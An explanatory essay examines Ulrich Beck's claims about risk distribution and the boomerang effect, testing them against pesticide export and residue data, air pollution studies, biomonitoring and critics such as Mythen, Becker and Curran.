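# Ulrich Beck on the boomerang effect and the distribution of risk and wealth

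## What did Beck claim about the distribution of risk and wealth?

Ulrich Beck (1944–2015) was a German sociologist best known for the concept of the "risk society", in which conflicts are increasingly about who suffers the dangers of industrial production rather than who gets the wealth it creates. Beck argued that these dangers spread through a population differently from wealth, which he summarized in the slogan "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic". He also argued that the dangers sooner or later return to the people who produce them or profit from them, which he called the boomerang effect. Sociologists have argued over the slogan ever since, partly because it is hard to tell exactly what it claims.

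### Beck and his book

Beck came from Stolp in Pomerania, now Słupsk in Poland, and grew up in Hanover. He held chairs of sociology at Münster, at Bamberg and, from 1992 until his death, at Munich. The book that made him well known, *Risikogesellschaft* ("Risk Society"), dates from his years at Bamberg. Beck (1991) recalled in *Politik in der Risikogesellschaft* that when he first tried out the term "risk society" in 1984, people generally shook their heads.

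Beck finished the preface in April 1986. On 26 April a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union, and wind and rain carried its radioactivity across much of Europe. Beck added a hurried preamble in May, and the book came out on 25 September. These dates come from *Beck to the Future*, an essay that Veit Braun and Vicky Kluzik wrote in Soziopolis for the book's fortieth anniversary in September 2026. They count 25 printings and translations into 35 languages, and recall that for two decades large parts of German sociology could not avoid Beck's theses. Most sociology degrees have since dropped the book, although Braun and Kluzik find its themes surprisingly current.

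Beck worked out his main argument before Chernobyl, and the preamble he wrote afterwards is much more sweeping, so it matters which of the two is being quoted. Werner Glenewinkel and Erhard Treutner, who quote the preamble in HSPV NRW's *Risikogesellschaft* (2020), pick out the phrase "das Ende der 'anderen'", the end of the "others". Beck thought that earlier catastrophes had always left some boundary, real or symbolic, behind which the apparently unaffected could withdraw, and that this boundary was gone after Chernobyl.

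In the preface to *Risk Society* (English translation by Mark Ritter, 1992), Beck said the book was not empirical social research. He called it projective social theory, "without any methodological safeguards", written in the manner of someone in the early 1800s trying to make out the coming industrial age. Its statements about who suffers from what are therefore forecasts illustrated with examples, and Beck did not claim to have measured them.

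### Two logics of distribution

Beck used "modernization risk" to mean a danger that industrial and technical development itself produces. His usual examples in *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, the opening chapter, are radioactivity and the toxins in air, water and food. He acknowledged that people have always lived with danger, but argued that earlier dangers were different. The risks Columbus took were his own. Sailors who fell into the Thames in the early nineteenth century reportedly choked on its fumes before they could drown, but anyone could smell the river, and the cause was poor sanitation. The newer dangers come from too much industry. The senses mostly can't detect them, and they can harm people who live far away or are not yet born.

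Beck thought that such dangers could become central to politics only after technology and the welfare state had freed most people from outright poverty and industry had become destructive on a new scale. He dated the start of this change in West Germany to the early 1970s at the latest. He also wrote that the country was not yet a risk society, because conflicts over wealth and conflicts over danger overlapped.

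Beck contrasted a logic of wealth distribution with a logic of risk distribution. "Logic" here means roughly the pattern by which people come to have wealth or be exposed to risk.

| | Wealth | Modernization risks |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cases | Income, education, property | Radioactivity, pollutants, toxins in food |
| Supply | Scarce and wanted | Abundant and unwanted |
| What people do | Acquire | Avoid, deny, reinterpret, pass on |
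| How people know of it | They see and handle it | Through instruments, theories and expert dispute |
| Effect on other people | Ownership excludes them | Affliction deprives them of nothing |
| Political ideal | Equality | Safety |

People know when they are hungry, but they may need measurements to learn that they are exposed to a risk such as radiation. In *Die Entmündigung der Sinne*, an article for a trade-union monthly, Beck (1987) argued that nobody in West Germany would have noticed anything after Chernobyl if the weather services had failed, the mass media had kept silent and the experts had not quarrelled. The lettuce was as green and crisp as ever. Whoever takes the measurements and sets the permitted limits therefore also decides, in part, how many victims are recorded. People can also be heavily exposed to a risk without knowing it, which rarely happens with poverty.

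The contrast between owning wealth and being afflicted by risk needs qualification. If a landlord owns a field, the tenant does not, and two classes with opposed interests can form as a result. Someone with lead in the blood, however, takes nothing from a neighbour without it. Beck sharpened the point in 1991, arguing that a wage cut becomes profit in the conflict between capital and labour, whereas pushing a danger onto somebody else does not in itself earn anything. Yet he counted avoided costs among the indirect advantages at stake. Although the sick do not make the healthy worse off, the healthy may well owe their health to the waste having gone elsewhere. Beck's own chapter describes hazardous industries moving to low-wage countries, which looks like such a case.

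### How Beck arrived at the slogan

Beck's opening chapter pays more attention to inequality than the slogan suggests on its own. Before he reaches it, he attacks an official West German report that called the population's exposure to lead harmless "on average". He replies that if two men have two apples and one man eats both, each has eaten one on average. Asking only about the average, he argues, already rules out unequal positions, and there may be groups for whom a level that is harmless on average is deadly. He is just as critical of pollution maps, because they assume that everybody in a polluted district suffers alike, whatever their income, job or diet, which he says "would have to be proved".

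Beck conceded that risks have historically followed the class pattern in reverse: "wealth accumulates at the top, risks at the bottom". He held that this was still true of some central kinds of risk. Unskilled workers lose their jobs more often than skilled ones, radiation and toxic chemicals at work concentrate in certain occupations, and cheap housing stands near the factories. The wealthy, among whom he counted people rich in power or education, can buy safety. They choose where to live, keep a second house, and know enough to avoid the liver of old steers, which is high in lead. Beck did not conclude from this that the old inequalities grow stronger on a new level, though he wrote that one could. He thought that conclusion missed what is central to how risks are distributed.

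Beck reasoned that individuals can escape a danger confined to particular places or products, but that they have fewer ways to do so as dangers grow, even as sellers advertise these more loudly. Careful shopping still helps with some foods, but all social strata share the same water supply. Forests were dying in idyllic countryside far from any industry, which Beck took as a sign that class barriers give no protection from the air everyone breathes. In his view, only people who stopped eating, drinking and breathing would be effectively protected, and even then only up to a point.

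Beck presents the slogan here, a page after the concession, as his argument reduced to a formula. He restricts it almost at once, saying that risks have an equalizing effect "within their scope and among those affected by them". Smog over an industrial city may affect everyone under it alike, but that doesn't show how often the city has smog compared with a mountain resort, or who could afford to leave for the weekend. Taken strictly, the restriction makes the slogan almost true by definition, since it compares only people who are exposed to the same risk. The slogan has content because Beck also claims that risks are spreading and that there are fewer and fewer ways to escape them.

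The German wording is "Not ist hierarchisch, Smog ist demokratisch". "Not" means need, hardship or distress, and is broader than "Armut", the ordinary word for poverty. Ritter translated "Not" as "poverty", while a German conference paper published in 2006, *"Not ist hierarchisch, Smog ist demokratisch" oder "Umweltbelastungen sind sozial ungleich verteilt"?*, has "neediness" in its English title. The difference is small but matters a little, because "poverty is hierarchic" is nearly a truism, since to be poor is to stand low in a hierarchy, whereas the German sentence is about who suffers hardship.

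Beck used "Not" in this sense elsewhere. MSZ's *Risiko!* (1988), a hostile review in a Marxist magazine, quotes a passage in which he argues that people always feel material "Not" when it affects them, but can be affected by risks without feeling them. In 1987 Beck grouped "Not" with violence and misery as selective, meaning that they strike some people and spare others. The slogan therefore compares two kinds of suffering and is not about wealth as such. Smog is an odd example of the second kind because it is visible and fairly local, while the dangers that interested Beck most are neither.

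### Three readings of the slogan

Three different claims can shelter under the slogan, and Beck's text lends some support to each.

The boldest claim is that everyone is already equally exposed, meaning that the same amount of a hazard reaches each person. The 2006 conference paper treats this claim as a core of the risk-society debate ("alle gleichermaßen betroffen", all equally affected) and argues against it. Beck did make statements that his critics could cite. He writes in the chapter that smog affects everyone equally, and in the 1987 article that nuclear and many chemical dangers affect rich and poor without distinction.

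Both passages are narrower than they look. In the smog passage, Beck says that smog strikes people regardless of their share in *producing* it, which concerns guilt rather than income. The 1987 statement covers nuclear and many chemical dangers, in an article written within a year of the fallout. As a general account of pollution, equal exposure contradicts the example of the apples and the concession about risks at the bottom. It also contradicts a later part of the chapter, where Beck warns that the worldwide equalization of risk positions must not hide new inequalities within it. There he describes a systematic attraction between extreme poverty and extreme risk. His main example is Bhopal, the Indian city where a toxic cloud from a chemical factory killed about 3,000 people within a week in 1984.

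Beck also makes a weaker claim, that social differences shrink as the dangers grow. Right after the slogan, he writes that the expansion of modernization risks "relativizes" these differences. Towards the end of the chapter, he says that the better placed lose their advantages as the damage mounts, and that "in the limiting case" rich and poor countries, city and countryside all come under the same levelling pressure. This claim describes a direction of change, so it can be true while exposure is still very unequal.

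Whether growing danger evens out exposure between rich and poor, as Beck claimed, depends on how the danger grows. In an invented example, a rich household has an exposure of 10 and a poor one has an exposure of 30. If a new contaminant in the shared air and water adds 100 to both, the figures become 110 and 130. The ratio falls from 3 to about 1.2, which is the levelling Beck described, but the gap stays at 20. If the existing pollution instead grows fivefold and is distributed as before, the figures become 50 and 150. The ratio then stays at 3, and the gap widens from 20 to 100.

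So the levelling claim holds only for dangers that add a common background, as fallout does, and not for those that multiply existing exposure. It also requires that the rich cannot escape the danger. If the rich household in the example of 110 and 130 buys a filter that removes half of whatever comes in, it takes in 55 against the poor household's 130, a ratio of about 2.4. However much background is added, the ratio never drops below 2. This is why Beck needed his argument that escape routes are shrinking.

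Nearly equal exposures can also cause very different harm. If illness sets in at an exposure of 120, the poor household at 130 falls ill and the other, at 110, does not. People also differ in vulnerability, meaning how much harm a given exposure does to them, which depends on their health, money and protection. Beck recognised this, at least in outline, when he noted that the same pollutant can mean quite different things for people of different ages, diets or types of work.

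Beck's most modest claim, and the one best supported in his writing, is that no group is securely exempt from risk. In 1987 he repeated the old law that riches collect at the top and risks at the bottom, and said that it still held in many areas. But he added that in a certain sense it no longer held for nuclear and chemical dangers, because even the rich and powerful are not safe from them. He evidently saw no contradiction in saying that people are unequally exposed and that nobody is exempt, and there is none. In the 1991 introduction he similarly said that nobody wins at what he called ecological roulette, though some people have relative and temporary advantages.

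Beck distinguished class positions from risk positions. A class position is a person's place in the distribution of wealth, income and education; a risk position is a person's place in the distribution of modernization risks. The two can coincide, as they did around the factories of Bhopal, but Beck argued that they are structured differently. In class conflict, owners face non-owners, and each side can build a lasting identity on that opposition. People harmed by a toxin face, at most, people who have not been harmed *yet*, and the discovery of a waste dump can move a family from one group to the other overnight. Beck therefore expected conflicts over risk to cut across classes, and pointed to the citizens' movements against nuclear energy and toxic waste, which drew members from different classes, parties and age groups. He was much less sure that these movements would last. He wrote that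 class societies are driven by hunger and risk societies by fear, and he did not know whether fear could hold a political movement together.

The modest reading, that the powerful have no secure exemption from risk, leaves open how often the danger reaches them and how badly it affects them when it does. On this reading, a household at 10 and a household at 130 are both "not safe", and so is somebody with a one-in-a-million chance of harm.

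## How does the boomerang effect work, and how often does the danger return?

Beck argued that the powerful were not exempt from industrial dangers, because these dangers not only spread but also come back. In *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, he at first separates these two ideas. Global spread means that a hazard turns up far from its source. For example, acid rain had damaged lakes in Canada, and DDT had reached penguins in the Antarctic. The boomerang effect is part of this spread "and yet clearly differentiated from it", because the danger has to return to those who produce it or profit from it.

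Pollution can spread without returning to those who produced it, as it did in Norway and Sweden. By Beck's account, these countries had hardly any heavily polluting industry, yet their trees were dying from other countries' emissions. The losses fell on Scandinavian forests and not on the foreign factories. A farmer who poisons his own field, by contrast, suffers the harm without the pollution having to spread. Establishing a boomerang effect therefore requires knowing who made the hazard and who suffers from it, not only that pollution is everywhere.

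### Farming and its own soil

Beck's first example is West German agriculture. Artificial fertilizer use rose from 143 to 378 kilograms per hectare between 1951 and 1983, and agricultural chemical use rose from 25,000 to 35,000 tonnes between 1975 and 1983. Grain yields doubled, while potato yields rose by 20 percent. If both crops received the average amount of fertilizer, a tonne of grain took about a third more fertilizer in 1983 than in 1951, and a tonne of potatoes took more than twice as much.

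These figures show diminishing returns but not yet a boomerang, since harvests were still growing. For Beck, the boomerang is the damage the chemicals do to the land. The soil loses fertility, useful plants and animals disappear, and erosion becomes more likely, so farming damages what it depends on. His evidence is mostly a list of threatened species, and he gives no figure for harvests lost to exhausted soil. (The English edition lists 519 of 680 plant species "in Greenland" as endangered, presumably a mistranslation of *Grünland*, grassland.)

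If the harm comes back in this way, it comes back to the farmer. Elsewhere in the chapter, Beck describes how European Community policy pressures farmers to overproduce with heavy use of fertilizer in order to survive. The fertilizer company loses nothing when the soil wears out, and it may well sell more. Beck recognized this. He wrote that modernization risks are "big business" for the winners because the demand they create never runs out, and he pointed to chemists who make people sick and then sell them pills for it. His chapter therefore also offers a good explanation of why the harm might not return to those who profit from it.

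### Losing the value of what one owns

Beck thought the danger could also return as a loss of money, property or legitimacy, without making anybody ill. In what he called ecological expropriation, owners keep the legal title to property that contamination has made useless or worthless. Dying forests bring down the price of woodland, and land near a planned nuclear or coal-fired power plant loses value before the plant exists. News of poisoned fish ruins people who fish for a living. These losses can occur even when nothing is contaminated, because buyers avoid anything they believe to be contaminated.

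It's less clear that the people who cause the danger are the ones who lose. When land prices fall around a new power plant, the neighbours are poorer, and the company that builds the plant may be able to buy more land cheaply. During a smog alert the polluting factories have to stop, so the harm does return to them, but Beck adds that other factories have to stop too. He also observes that smog hurt business at health resorts, though their managers had lobbied against setting standards.

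Producers are hit more directly when the public blames them. Sales drop, courts and inspectors get involved, and the company has to spend heavily to win back trust. This form of the boomerang effect depends more on journalists, judges and voters than on wind and water carrying pollution back. Beck insisted that such accusations have social effects whether or not they are scientifically valid, and that companies defend themselves with their own "counter-science". Harmful firms can therefore escape the consequences, and harmless ones can be ruined.

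### Bhopal, Villa Parisi and the way back

Beck's most ambitious example of the boomerang effect involves rich and poor countries. Hazardous industries move to poor countries, where wages are low, safety rules are largely unenforced, and people who fear hunger worry less about a poison they can't see. Beck takes that choice seriously because agricultural chemicals had raised food production by 30 percent or more in the countries that adopted them. But workers who can neither read the warnings nor afford protective clothing use the chemicals carelessly. He cites a German development expert who saw people in Sri Lanka spreading DDT with their bare hands. Some of the crops then go to rich countries, which want cheap food, and the pesticides return in "fruit, cacao beans and tea leaves".

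To show what happens in countries that take in polluting industry, Beck reprinted long passages from the news magazine *Der Spiegel*. One describes Villa Parisi, a slum of 15,000 people beside the refineries and chemical works of Cubatão in Brazil. The rain was so acidic that residents had to replace their corrugated iron roofs every year. Most of the children had asthma, bronchitis or illnesses of the nose, throat and skin, and the supermarkets sold gas masks. The town's emission meter had broken down after eighteen months, apparently because of the pollution. A Brazilian planning minister had boasted in 1972 that "Brazil can still afford to import pollution".

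The other passage is about Bhopal, where the gas settled over 65 square kilometres of crowded city. In the first days, *Der Spiegel* expected 20,000 people to go blind and estimated that up to 200,000 had been injured. Beck thought both places showed how poverty attracts risk, and he added that the people who choose the sites for such factories know what they are doing.

Bhopal and Cubatão fit the boomerang effect poorly. The gas at Bhopal harmed people there, and Cubatão's acid rain fell locally. Neither reached the shareholders of Union Carbide, the American company that had a plant in Cubatão and whose Indian subsidiary ran the one in Bhopal. Beck nevertheless wrote that the misery these hazards cause in the Third World, unlike material poverty, is "contagious for the wealthy", a claim that depends entirely on the pesticides in the food.

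### From producers to everyone

Beck's description of whom the danger strikes changes over the chapter. At first it catches up with "those who produce or profit" from it. In the next sentence it threatens "the rich and powerful", many of whom had no part in making pesticides. A page later he says that perpetrator and victim "sooner or later become identical", with nuclear war as the extreme case, and soon after that he writes that "in a wholesale, egalitarian way it impairs everyone". When he discusses the tea leaves, the boomerang strikes "wealthy countries". By that wording, the danger has returned when a Munich family drinks contaminated tea, even though the family had no part in making the pesticide.

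A defender of the boomerang effect might say that everyone in an industrial society produces risk, but then it is trivially true that the harm returns to the perpetrators. Beck comes close to this defence when he describes a "general complicity" in which farmers, authorities and scientists all pass the blame along. However, he attacks this way of thinking because it lets each of them carry on without responsibility.

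The shift matters because the boomerang effect is supposed to give producers a reason to stop. Suppose a pesticide manufacturer's director eats the same food as the other 450 million or so people in the European Union. He can expect to bear about one part in 450 million of any harm from the residues, while the profit goes to him and a few others. Even a danger that returned to everybody would therefore give him little reason to stop.

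For a hazard sent abroad to return in full, then, five things have to be true:

1. It persists long enough to make the journey.
2. Something carries it back, such as food, air or water.
3. Filters, inspections and import controls fail to stop it.
4. What gets through is enough to do real harm.
5. The harm reaches the people who produced the hazard or profited from it, and not merely consumers in their country.

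### Banned pesticides, out and back

The European Union is a good place to test this, because it bans many pesticides on its own farms, still lets companies make them for export, and checks imported food for residues. Public Eye, a Swiss campaign group, and Unearthed, a journalism project funded by Greenpeace UK, collected hundreds of the notices that companies must file before exporting such chemicals. According to Public Eye's *Sharp rise in EU export trade in banned pesticides*, the notices for 2024 covered almost 122,000 tonnes, up from 81,000 in 2018. The number of substances rose from 41 to 75.

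These are the companies' own estimates, made before the year's first shipment, and actual exports may differ. Much of the increase also comes from reclassification. The EU banned dozens of pesticides after 2018, and those that companies could continue to export were then counted as banned products. The 50 percent rise therefore does not mean that Europe exports 50 percent more hazardous pesticides than before.

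The largest buyer was the United States, followed by Brazil, so the trade does not run only from rich countries to poor ones. Still, 71 of the 93 destination countries had low or middle incomes, according to Unearthed's *EU banned pesticide trade expands despite promises to end it* (2025), and Foodservice Footprint's *Pesticide problem persists despite bans* puts their share of the exports at over half. The European Commission promised in October 2020 to end the trade, but on 4 December 2026 Euronews' *EU exports of banned pesticides surge despite Brussels' pledge to stop* (2026) still gave the 2024 tonnage and described the pledge as unfulfilled.

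Some banned pesticides do reach European food. Medina Pastor, Carrasco Cabrera and colleagues (2026) compiled the official checks for the European Food Safety Authority in *The 2024 European Union report on pesticide residues in food*. In random sampling of twelve common foods, 2.6 percent of samples from outside the participating European countries exceeded the legal limit after allowing for measurement error, compared with 0.8 percent of samples from inside them. In the larger national programmes the rates were 5.2 and 1.0 percent, but sampling in those programmes deliberately targets foods more likely to break the limit, so it does not represent the market as a whole.

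Chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that the EU stopped approving in 2020, also exceeded the limit in tea, one of Beck's examples, in green tea from China and Sri Lanka. The checks show that banned substances enter the EU, but they don't prove that these were exported from it, because a laboratory can identify the chlorpyrifos in a tea leaf but not the company that made it. Poland, an EU member, was also among the countries with the most chlorpyrifos findings.

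Import controls keep out some contaminated products. Inspectors took 39,433 samples from products that the EU had singled out for closer checks at the border. Of these, 1,403 failed, and the consignments they came from did not enter the market. The EU has also passed a law against importing food with residues of two neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, but its companies still export neonicotinoids in large quantities.

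What gets through seems to do little harm, as far as anyone has measured. Medina Pastor and colleagues assessed long-term exposure to 334 substances. For 333 of them, the estimated chance that a person would exceed the acceptable daily intake was below one in a million. The exception was the fungicide pyrimethanil, for which the chance was 0.2 to 1.2 percent in seven population groups. For 55 substances, the chance of exceeding the single-day limit ranged up to 0.6 percent. Exceeding these limits does not necessarily make anyone ill, because regulators usually set them at one hundredth of the dose that had no harmful effect in animals.

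The overall conclusion was that the risk to consumers is low, but it was based on forty foods, which did not include tea or cocoa, two of the three products Beck named. The calculation also considered each substance separately, a practice Beck criticized when he wrote that insignificant amounts can add up. In earlier assessments, combined effects on the nervous system, the thyroid and the development of the face and skull were within the threshold set by regulators.

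The consumer group foodwatch (2025) uses Beck's image when it says that exported pesticides come back "like a toxic boomerang". As evidence, it reports that nearly one in ten food samples in Europe contains residues of pesticides no longer authorized there. But a detectable residue can be far below any harmful dose, and some residues may come from European fields.

### Counting the harm abroad

Nobody has a good count of pesticide poisonings. A World Health Organization task force estimated in 1990 that about a million unintentional cases occur each year, with some 20,000 deaths. In 2020 four researchers from the Pesticide Action Network, which campaigns against hazardous pesticides, put the number at 385 million. Dunn, Reed and Neumann (2021), who worked for the manufacturer Bayer and the industry association CropLife, objected in *Letter to the editor* that this looked too high.

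*Retraction Note* (Boedeker, Watts and colleagues, 2024) records that the journal retracted the 2020 estimate and that all four researchers disagreed with the decision. The main fault was that some surveys had asked farmers whether they had *ever* suffered pesticide poisoning, and the calculation treated the answers as yearly figures. In a hypothetical group of 100 farmers, if 40 had each been poisoned once in twenty years of work, there would be an average of two cases a year, not 40. The same team has since published a new estimate in *Worldwide unintentional acute pesticide poisonings* (Boedeker, Watts and colleagues, 2026), using studies from 2006 to 2023 and WHO death records to build the world total from regional figures.

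The old and much lower WHO figure is enough for a comparison with the residues. It covers people who fell ill or died, typically after handling or breathing a pesticide. The European figures give the chance that somebody's diet exceeds a cautious limit, so the two can't be converted into each other. The poisonings are acute, whereas the worry about residues is mostly about slow effects, which are much harder to count. The poisonings also involve all pesticides, most of which may have nothing to do with European exports, so it would be wrong to attribute them to the export trade. Still, the known cases of serious harm are among people who work with pesticides or live near them, while the harm from residues in Europe is an estimated possibility.

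Even that possibility concerns people who eat the food, while the manufacturers are more exposed to lawsuits. Public Eye reports that hundreds of American farmers with Parkinson's disease are suing the Swiss company Syngenta over its weedkiller paraquat and say that it failed to warn them. Syngenta says that its exports in general comply with the rules and respect the importing countries' sovereignty. Contaminated tea has not been shown to impose costs on a company that sold the hazard, but the lawsuit will do so if the farmers win.

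The exports also face political pressure. The European Parliament's *Exports of chemicals banned in the EU* (2025), a question put to the Commission in October 2025, contrasted the exports with the EU's promise of stronger action on residues. In December 2026 a coalition of campaigners used the anniversary of Bhopal to attack the trade, according to PAN Europe's *The EU keeps violating human rights through massive exports of banned pesticides* (2026). This pressure resembles the loss of legitimacy that Beck described, but it had not stopped the exports six years after the Commission's promise.

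### How rare is a return?

In *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?* (2005), the British sociologist Mythen wrote that the boomerang "rarely returns to the pitcher". Citing David Goldblatt's *Social Theory and the Environment* (1995), he said that boomerang effects are more often the exception than the rule, mainly because the affluent can buy their way out of danger. He also noted that plant workers and people nearby suffered the worst harm at both Bhopal and Chernobyl.

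Beck's phrase about people who "produce or profit" is ambiguous. The workers at Bhopal were producers in the plain sense of the word, and the danger reached them immediately. If they are included, the boomerang effect is common and has been since the first factories. But Beck presented it as new that the hazard strikes the rich and powerful, and on that reading Mythen is probably right about bodily harm. Mythen is less convincing about money and reputation, which he hardly considers in this passage. He also doesn't count how often the danger returns, which would be difficult because someone would first have to define what qualifies as creating a danger.

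Beck claims that every hazard reaches its producers at some later time. A case of return supports this claim, but no amount of waiting can refute it, because Beck can always reply that the return is still to come. The claim becomes testable when somebody adds a deadline, or a mechanism that implies one. Beck had access to a case that anyone could test by drilling a well. West German government advisers had warned in 1985 that nitrate from fertilizer was seeping towards the deep groundwater and could arrive after years or decades, depending on how fast the water flowed.

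The claim that hazards return to the people who profit from them is most naturally tested within those people's lifetimes. Beck wrote that some hazards take effect only in the lifetimes of the victims' children, and by then the original producers may be dead or may have sold their shares. After forty years, pesticide residues are still arriving in tea and cacao, and official monitoring gives no sign that they have hurt the people who made the pesticides.

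## Do modern risks fall more heavily on the poor?

Modern risks mostly do fall more heavily on the poor, as far as researchers have measured. Poor people tend to breathe dirtier air than rich people, and the same air seems to harm them more. But some industrial chemicals turn up at higher levels in the bodies of the well-off.

The best-known reply to Beck's slogan comes from the sociologist Alan Scott, who held in 2000 that smog follows the social hierarchy no less than poverty does, "so long as some places are less smoggy than others" (quoted in Mythen). Taken literally, Scott's condition is too weak, because the rich may live in the smoggier places, as they do in some expensive city centres. Smog is hierarchical only if the poor live in smoggier places more often than the rich do.

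Scott's remark counts against the idea that everyone is equally exposed, but not against Beck's more modest claim that nobody is safe. Mythen introduces the remark by saying that the wealthy can hope only for relative, never absolute, security, and Beck could have agreed with that.

### Air pollution by income

The most useful measurements are of fine particles, which are small enough to get deep into the lungs. In *Global air pollution exposure and poverty* (2023), Jun Rentschler and Nadezda Leonova combined pollution and population maps for 211 countries and territories with poverty estimates from household surveys. They found that 7.3 billion people, more than nine in ten, live where the yearly average exceeds the World Health Organization's guideline of 5 micrograms per cubic metre. Of these, 716 million live on less than $1.90 a day.

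By that threshold, unsafe air is close to universal, which fits Beck's argument. But the threshold puts a place at 6 micrograms in the same category as one at 60. Pollution was especially high in lower-middle-income countries, which rely more on dirty industries and technologies, so the poorest countries don't necessarily have the dirtiest outdoor air. These maps also leave out smoke from indoor cooking fires, which mainly affects the poor.

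Abdulrahman Jbaily and colleagues (2022), in *Air pollution exposure disparities across US population and income groups*, matched particle levels in the United States to census data by postal area for 2000 to 2016. From 2004 on, low-income areas consistently had higher average particle levels than high-income areas. In 2016, the average concentration was also 13.7 percent higher for the Black population than for the white population.

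American air became cleaner over the period, but disparities in exposure relative to official safety standards grew. This is roughly the reverse of Beck's levelling argument. Removing pollution that everyone shares can widen the relative gap in exposure between rich and poor, even as everyone's air improves.

Gabriele Bolte and colleagues compared traffic pollution around the homes of young children in LISA, a German cohort study. Anja Becker cites their work in *"Not ist hierarchisch, Smog ist demokratisch" oder "Umweltbelastungen sind sozial ungleich verteilt"?* as evidence that this pollution was unequally distributed across social groups in several German regions. She also reports that worse-off people more often live along main roads and next to heavy industry. She gives no figures for the size of the difference, but thinks it is smaller than in the United States, where rich and poor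 live further apart and ethnic discrimination adds to the separation.

Becker also mentions that West Germany had a "policy of high chimneys", which spread airborne pollutants more evenly. Tall chimneys reduce pollution near the factory by sending some of it farther away. Part of the equal exposure to air pollution that Beck saw may therefore have come from this policy.

### Which pollution, and whose

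Environmental justice research, the field that Becker sets against Beck, studies how pollution is spread across social groups. It grew out of protests in the United States in the 1980s, first by groups from the Black civil rights movement, against the unequal distribution of pollution. Researchers then studied waste incinerators, toxic dumps and the lead paint that harmed many African American children in old city apartments. Beck, writing his book at about the same time, came to nearly the opposite conclusion.

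Becker suspects that the two sides had different pollutants in mind. She uses a classification by Werner Maschewsky, a German researcher on environmental justice, to ask which account each type of pollution fits.

| How the pollution spreads | Example | Account it seems to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Within a small area | Arsenic in soil near copper smelters | Environmental justice |
| For a short time | Noise from single aircraft or motorcycles | Environmental justice |
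| Over a wide area | PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, in animals near the poles | Beck, at first sight |
| For a long time | Ultraviolet radiation in summer | Beck, at first sight |
| Over a wide area and a long time | Iodine-131 after Chernobyl | Beck |
| Almost everywhere, permanently | Dioxin in the air | Beck |

Some of the examples are odd. Iodine-131, for instance, loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so it is hardly a long-lasting burden. But the classification explains much of the disagreement. Becker argues that the pollution people encounter most often and notice most is local, and that Beck's thesis doesn't cover most of it. That seems plausible, though she doesn't count cases or compare the harm.

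She acknowledges that she is testing a simplified version of Beck's argument. She grants that he qualified his claims in several places, but says that the qualifications play no part in his conclusions and that readers took up only the striking theses. This accurately describes how people used the slogan, but it is a little unfair to the book, where unequal exposure comes up repeatedly.

### Equal exposure, unequal harm

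Becker's second argument is about vulnerability, and it would hold even if everyone were equally exposed. Her example is Chernobyl, which at first seems to support Beck. Many residents of moderately contaminated parts of Ukraine and Belarus kept eating local produce because they had no other food. Strictly speaking, this shows higher exposure rather than greater vulnerability, since they took in more contamination.

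In *Air Pollution and Mortality at the Intersection of Race and Social Class*, Kevin Josey and colleagues (2023) came closer to isolating vulnerability. They followed about 73 million Americans aged 65 and over from 2000 to 2016 and estimated how much the death rate would change if fine particles fell from 12 to 8 micrograms per cubic metre. The estimated death rate was 3.7 percent lower among white people with higher incomes and 6.0 percent lower among white people with low incomes, so the same improvement in outdoor air seems to have helped the poor more.

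Income alone did not explain the differences, because the reduction was 6.9 percent for Black people with higher incomes and 6.1 percent for those with low incomes. The comparison also does not fully separate exposure from vulnerability, because poorer people may live in draughtier homes or work outdoors, and so breathe in more particles at the same measured level.

Beck's levelling argument is entirely about exposure, so even where it holds, differences in vulnerability like these can remain.

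### The chemicals of the well-off

Biomonitoring, which measures chemicals in blood or urine, shows a more mixed pattern. In *Associations between socioeconomic status and environmental toxicant concentrations in adults in the USA*, Jessica Tyrrell and colleagues (2013) used national health surveys from 2001 to 2010 and found consistent links between income and 18 measurements. About half were higher in poorer people, as environmental justice research would suggest. Poorer people had more lead, cadmium and bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. Richer people had more mercury, arsenic and thallium, as well as more of two persistent fluorinated chemicals and a sunscreen ingredient.

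Diet explained part of this, since richer people ate more fish and shellfish. A German federal survey of children in 2003–06 found a similar split. Children of lower social status had more lead in their blood, while those of higher status had more PCBs and more of a breakdown product of DDT, apparently because their mothers had breastfed them for longer.

These findings support Beck more than anything in the air pollution data does. The rich took in more of certain poisons because of things that money and education encourage, and they probably didn't know it, which fits Beck's account of invisible dangers. Still, a higher concentration does not necessarily mean illness. A rich person who learns about the mercury can also easily eat something else, whereas someone whose apartment has lead paint may have to move.

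### Mythen and Hurricane Katrina

Mythen objects that Beck bases a general theory on the most catastrophic examples. He says Beck treats nuclear accidents, genetic technology and environmental damage as if they had the same consequences, and confuses calculable risks with hypothetical dangers. This confusion is the more serious problem, because even if a nuclear war would spare nobody, car exhaust may still be unevenly distributed.

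The first complaint is only partly right about the opening chapter of Beck's 1986 book. The chapter also discusses many ordinary hazards, such as lead and nitrate, but Beck bases his claim that risk levels class differences on the hazards that everyone shares.

Mythen also says that risk has been "superimposed upon" problems of class and poverty rather than replacing them. This is closer to Beck's view than Mythen suggests, because Beck (1986) expected conflicts over risk to join the older conflicts over wealth sooner or later.

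Mythen's main example of money buying safety is Hurricane Katrina, which struck New Orleans in August 2005. He points out that the city's poor, most of them African American, had no transport to get out.

Katrina is good evidence that escape costs money, but it is an odd test of Beck's theory. Mythen's own summary of the theory lists hurricanes as natural hazards, which Beck contrasted with manufactured risks. One can answer that people designed and built the levees and floodwalls whose failure let in most of the water. Deaths also did not follow income alone. Joan Brunkhard and colleagues (2008) found in *Hurricane Katrina Deaths, Louisiana, 2005* that about half of the dead were 75 or older, though in New Orleans Black adults died at 1.7 to 4 times the rate of white adults.

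The sociologist Emanuel Deutschmann repeats the objection in Wespennest (2026). He calls the smog thesis empirically untenable and says it was already wrong about Chernobyl, where damage to health decreased with distance from the reactor. But distance from the reactor is not a measure of class, and the people who took the greatest risks at the site included engineers and doctors as well as soldiers and building workers. Chernobyl shows clearly that exposure varied, but much less clearly that it varied with income.

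### Curran's argument that risk strengthens class

Mythen and Becker argue that class still matters. The Canadian sociologist Dean Curran goes further, arguing that it matters more as risks grow. In *Risk society and the distribution of bads* (2013), he argues that Beck could dismiss class only by treating risk as catastrophic and undifferentiated. If dangers vary in severity, Curran contends, differences in wealth decide who faces the worse ones.

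Horváth (2017), in *Risk Society in Housing*, describes how a disaster with lasting effects comes to fall more heavily on the poor. At first the contamination may affect all classes alike. Then people with enough money move to the least affected areas, and the others stay where they are. After a while, the more contaminated areas are also the poorer ones.

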